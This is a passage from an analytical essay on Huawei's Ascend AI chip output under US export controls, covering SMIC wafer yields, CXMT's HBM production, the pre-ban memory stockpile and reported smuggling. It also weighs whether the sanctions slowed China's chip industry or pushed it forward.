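A wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Around 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Huawei would need about 3,500 wafers a month for all the Ascend 950s in the table, or 6% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. (It could do with fewer if it sold dies with faulty cores switched off.)

The share of SMIC's capacity that Huawei needs depends heavily on yield. If only 35% of phone dies worked, fewer than 5% of the larger Ascend dies would, and Huawei would need nearly half of that capacity. But Huawei could hardly have mass-produced a chip with so few working dies. It shrank the Ascend dies from the 910C's 665 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are more likely to work.

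Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC has to divide its capacity among Ascend chips, phone chips and chips for Huawei's Chinese competitor Cambricon. If Huawei put a folded chip in 40 million phones a year, it would need about 13,000 wafers a month for them, nearly four times as many as for the Ascend 950s. Using LogicFolding in phones could therefore leave fewer wafers for AI chips, although there should be enough for both in 2026.

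SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of its wafer to the finished processor, compared with three on similar TSMC nodes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. The longer production time does not limit output in the long run, but it can slow improvements in yield. If engineers wait for finished chips to find out whether a change worked, they can complete only one or two successive rounds of changes a year instead of four.

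More factories are on the way. SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on government orders. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and is building its own factories.

#### CXMT's memory

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the memory in computers and phones. It ranks fourth in the world but makes very little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

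Epoch AI uses these wafer figures to estimate how many Ascend chips can be made. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. It also treats the 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not its average for the year. Together, the five-month delay and the December assumption cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so small differences in how fast CXMT expanded during 2026 would change it a lot.

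Patel and colleagues' earlier forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 partly because Huawei changed the chip. The earlier forecast was for 910Cs, which need eight stacks each, or about 2 million in total. Epoch AI's estimate is for Ascend 950DTs, which need fewer than 1 million in total.

Both could be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. CFi.CN puts large deliveries of the 950DT at the end of 2026 or early 2027. If hardly any reach customers before January, Huawei's 2026 total falls to about 1.2 million chips, which together have 3% of Nvidia's computing power.

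#### The stockpile

Huawei has kept going mostly on memory it bought before the ban. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of China's 13 million stacks went to Huawei, at 16 gigabytes each:

10.4 million stacks × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Huawei used about 122 million of that in late 2024 and 2025, including the memory it lost in faulty packages. The remaining 45 million or so is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

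The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI assumed that two distributors of Samsung memory earned any revenue above their usual level from smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result speculative. Higher memory prices could also raise a distributor's revenue.

But smuggling matters to Huawei's customers. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM, and that traders were bringing it into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. This suggests that Huawei doesn't have enough memory to supply all its customers.

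Huawei's price for a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50% in two months because of HBM costs, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters' sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the card when it calculated that Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, gives 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At the new price, the B300 gives over six times as much. It also gives about twice the memory bandwidth per dollar, whereas the two cards were level on that measure at the price Epoch AI assumed.

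#### Ways around the shortage

Huawei's most successful response was to build a chip, the 950PR, without HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI infers that Huawei used something close to the low-power DRAM in phones, which CXMT makes in large amounts. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, but bandwidth matters less for processing prompts, the job Huawei sells the chip for.

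Patel and colleagues dismissed this kind of memory in 2025 as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use. They wrote that China would have no domestic AI chip industry without more foreign HBM. A year later, the 950PR made up half of Huawei's estimated output. Patel and colleagues were right about HBM but underestimated how far Huawei could design around it.

Huawei has also designed its own HBM. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), it will present a version with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, at a conference in February 2027. The design bonds five whole wafers in a stack, so it has the same yield problem as LogicFolding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of the stacks will, unless spare circuits can replace the faulty ones. A memory company still has to make the DRAM wafers, so Huawei still depends on CXMT.

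#### After memory

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for SMIC's dies. They may have been too optimistic about packaging and yield, but their figure is so far above any estimate of actual output that memory is clearly the limit for now.

Memory will matter less later. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

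2026: 73 times the usable HBM × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times

2028: 11 times the usable HBM × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times

CXMT could remove most of the memory shortage by 2028, but Huawei would still be behind Nvidia by a factor of 100 because Nvidia gets so much more computing out of each gigabyte. To close that gap, Huawei needs better transistors or stacked ones rather than more memory factories.

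### What still crosses the border

Huawei says its newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, contains no American-made components. *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026) adds that the company said much the same of its phones in 2019. The claim is plausible but narrow. A chip has few components that could be imported, and it can be free of American parts even if every machine used to make it was American. The claim also doesn't rule out parts from Korea or Japan.

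In 2025 Huawei still chose to buy phone memory from Samsung, though it could probably do without it if it accepted some drawbacks. Ahmad and Wagner took apart previous Huawei phones with the Kirin 9030 Pro and found 12 gigabytes of Samsung memory in one model. In the more expensive model, some phones had Samsung memory and others had CXMT's. The Samsung parts were made with a current process, so they were not old stock. CXMT's process is about one generation older, but its memory was good enough for the same phone.

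China's factories depend on foreign machines even more. One of ASML's older DUV models can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and ASML may still sell it to China, including to some of SMIC's factories. CXMT can still buy Japanese tools for etching the tiny holes that connect the layers of an HBM stack.

Even LogicFolding, Huawei's best-known way around the sanctions, probably depends on imported equipment. According to Epoch AI, the leading machines for bonding whole wafers come from EV Group, an Austrian company, and US export controls don't cover them. Sales of a related type of machine, which bonds single dies, have risen quickly. China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch company that makes these machines, went from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls do cover the tools that fill vertical holes with copper, which Huawei will need more of when it stacks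 three or more layers.

Chinese chip designers other than Huawei still use TSMC. Patel and colleagues point out that Xiaomi and Oppo have phone chips made there, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. They also believe that Huawei gets server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, though this is their own inference.

#### Qualcomm's licence

Technology may soon flow the other way as well. In October 2026 Downing relayed a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, the American company whose processors run many Android phones, would license patents behind LogicFolding. Patents are public, so Qualcomm can already read how the method works, but it needs a licence to use the method without risking a lawsuit.

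If the report is right, Qualcomm, which has access to TSMC's best processes, thinks Huawei's method is worth licensing, or at least that the patents are strong enough to cause trouble. That would be better evidence of the method's originality than anything Huawei has said. It would also show that companies can still trade ideas when their manufacturing is separated, because a licence moves no goods across the border. The licence would not help Huawei catch up, though, since Qualcomm could fold chips made of better transistors.

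#### Whether each side needs a complete chain

Neither side has so far survived in the way Liao's statement describes. Huawei has used Chinese factories, foreign machines, stockpiles and, according to several analysts, smuggled memory. Nvidia depends on suppliers in Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands. The United States is not self-sufficient either, since it backed down on design software restrictions when China held back rare earths.

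His argument is stronger as a warning. Huawei could lose any of its foreign suppliers, as it lost TSMC in 2020, and the HBM stockpile shows what happens when a replacement is late. But duplicating every supplier is expensive, and the replacements are worse for years. A company gains most by replacing the suppliers it is most likely to lose, which for Huawei means nearly all of them. Nvidia's greatest risk is losing the factories it relies on in Taiwan, and building an American copy of every other supplier would waste money.

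### Whether the sanctions slowed China or pushed it forward

The argument that US export controls slowed China starts with Huawei's low chip output. With enough HBM, Huawei could have made several times as many Ascends in 2026, and with EUV machines, SMIC could have made better ones more cheaply. The Council on Foreign Relations, which cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, argues for keeping the controls, and Patel and colleagues want stricter enforcement. Both are campaigning for a policy, but Huawei's prices and its requests that customers find memory are also evidence of the shortages they describe.

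Market share is a poor test of whether the sanctions helped China, because if a government removes the largest competitor, the others' share rises even if they make no more chips than before. People who think the sanctions helped can point to forecasts for Chinese chip suppliers. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate AI servers there.

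Huawei's investments are better evidence. It went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024, and it set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. It would hardly have done this if TSMC had still been making its chips. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that the controls on EUV made advanced chips more expensive and complicated for China to make, but did not stop its progress. They also say that sanctioning SMIC alone is less effective once other companies know its processes.

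Some of the progress would have happened without the US controls. Public investors have backed CXMT since the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched it in 2016, years before the controls began. The city's investment funds paid for about 80% of the first phase. CXMT later licensed patents originally from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from abroad. Its record profits in 2026 come mostly from the worldwide rise in memory prices.

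Both effects are probably real, but a ban takes away a part at once, while a domestic replacement takes years to build and may never be as good. The net effect depends on how soon the replacement makes up for the loss.

Of the layers of the supply chain, China is furthest behind in EUV lithography, which it has never been able to buy, and strongest in packaging, where it can still import most of the tools. If bans mainly spurred progress, we would expect the opposite. The comparison isn't quite fair, because governments tend to ban what is hardest to copy, and EUV would be difficult for China under any rules.

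HBM will be a fairer test, since the ban has a clear date and CXMT was already good at making ordinary memory. Huawei should enter 2027 with its HBM stockpile gone. If its output of chips with HBM drops and stays low, the ban will have slowed it for years. If output grows using CXMT's memory, CXMT will have replaced foreign HBM within about three years of the ban. Researchers will have to open the chips to see who made the memory, because the sales figures would look the same if Huawei used smuggled Samsung stacks.

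Huawei would face a harder test if Washington and Beijing both let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200s freely, because that would show whether its customers had been buying Ascend chips by choice. Even if they all left, Huawei would keep its factories and its engineers' experience, so its orders over several years would be a better test than those in the first few months.
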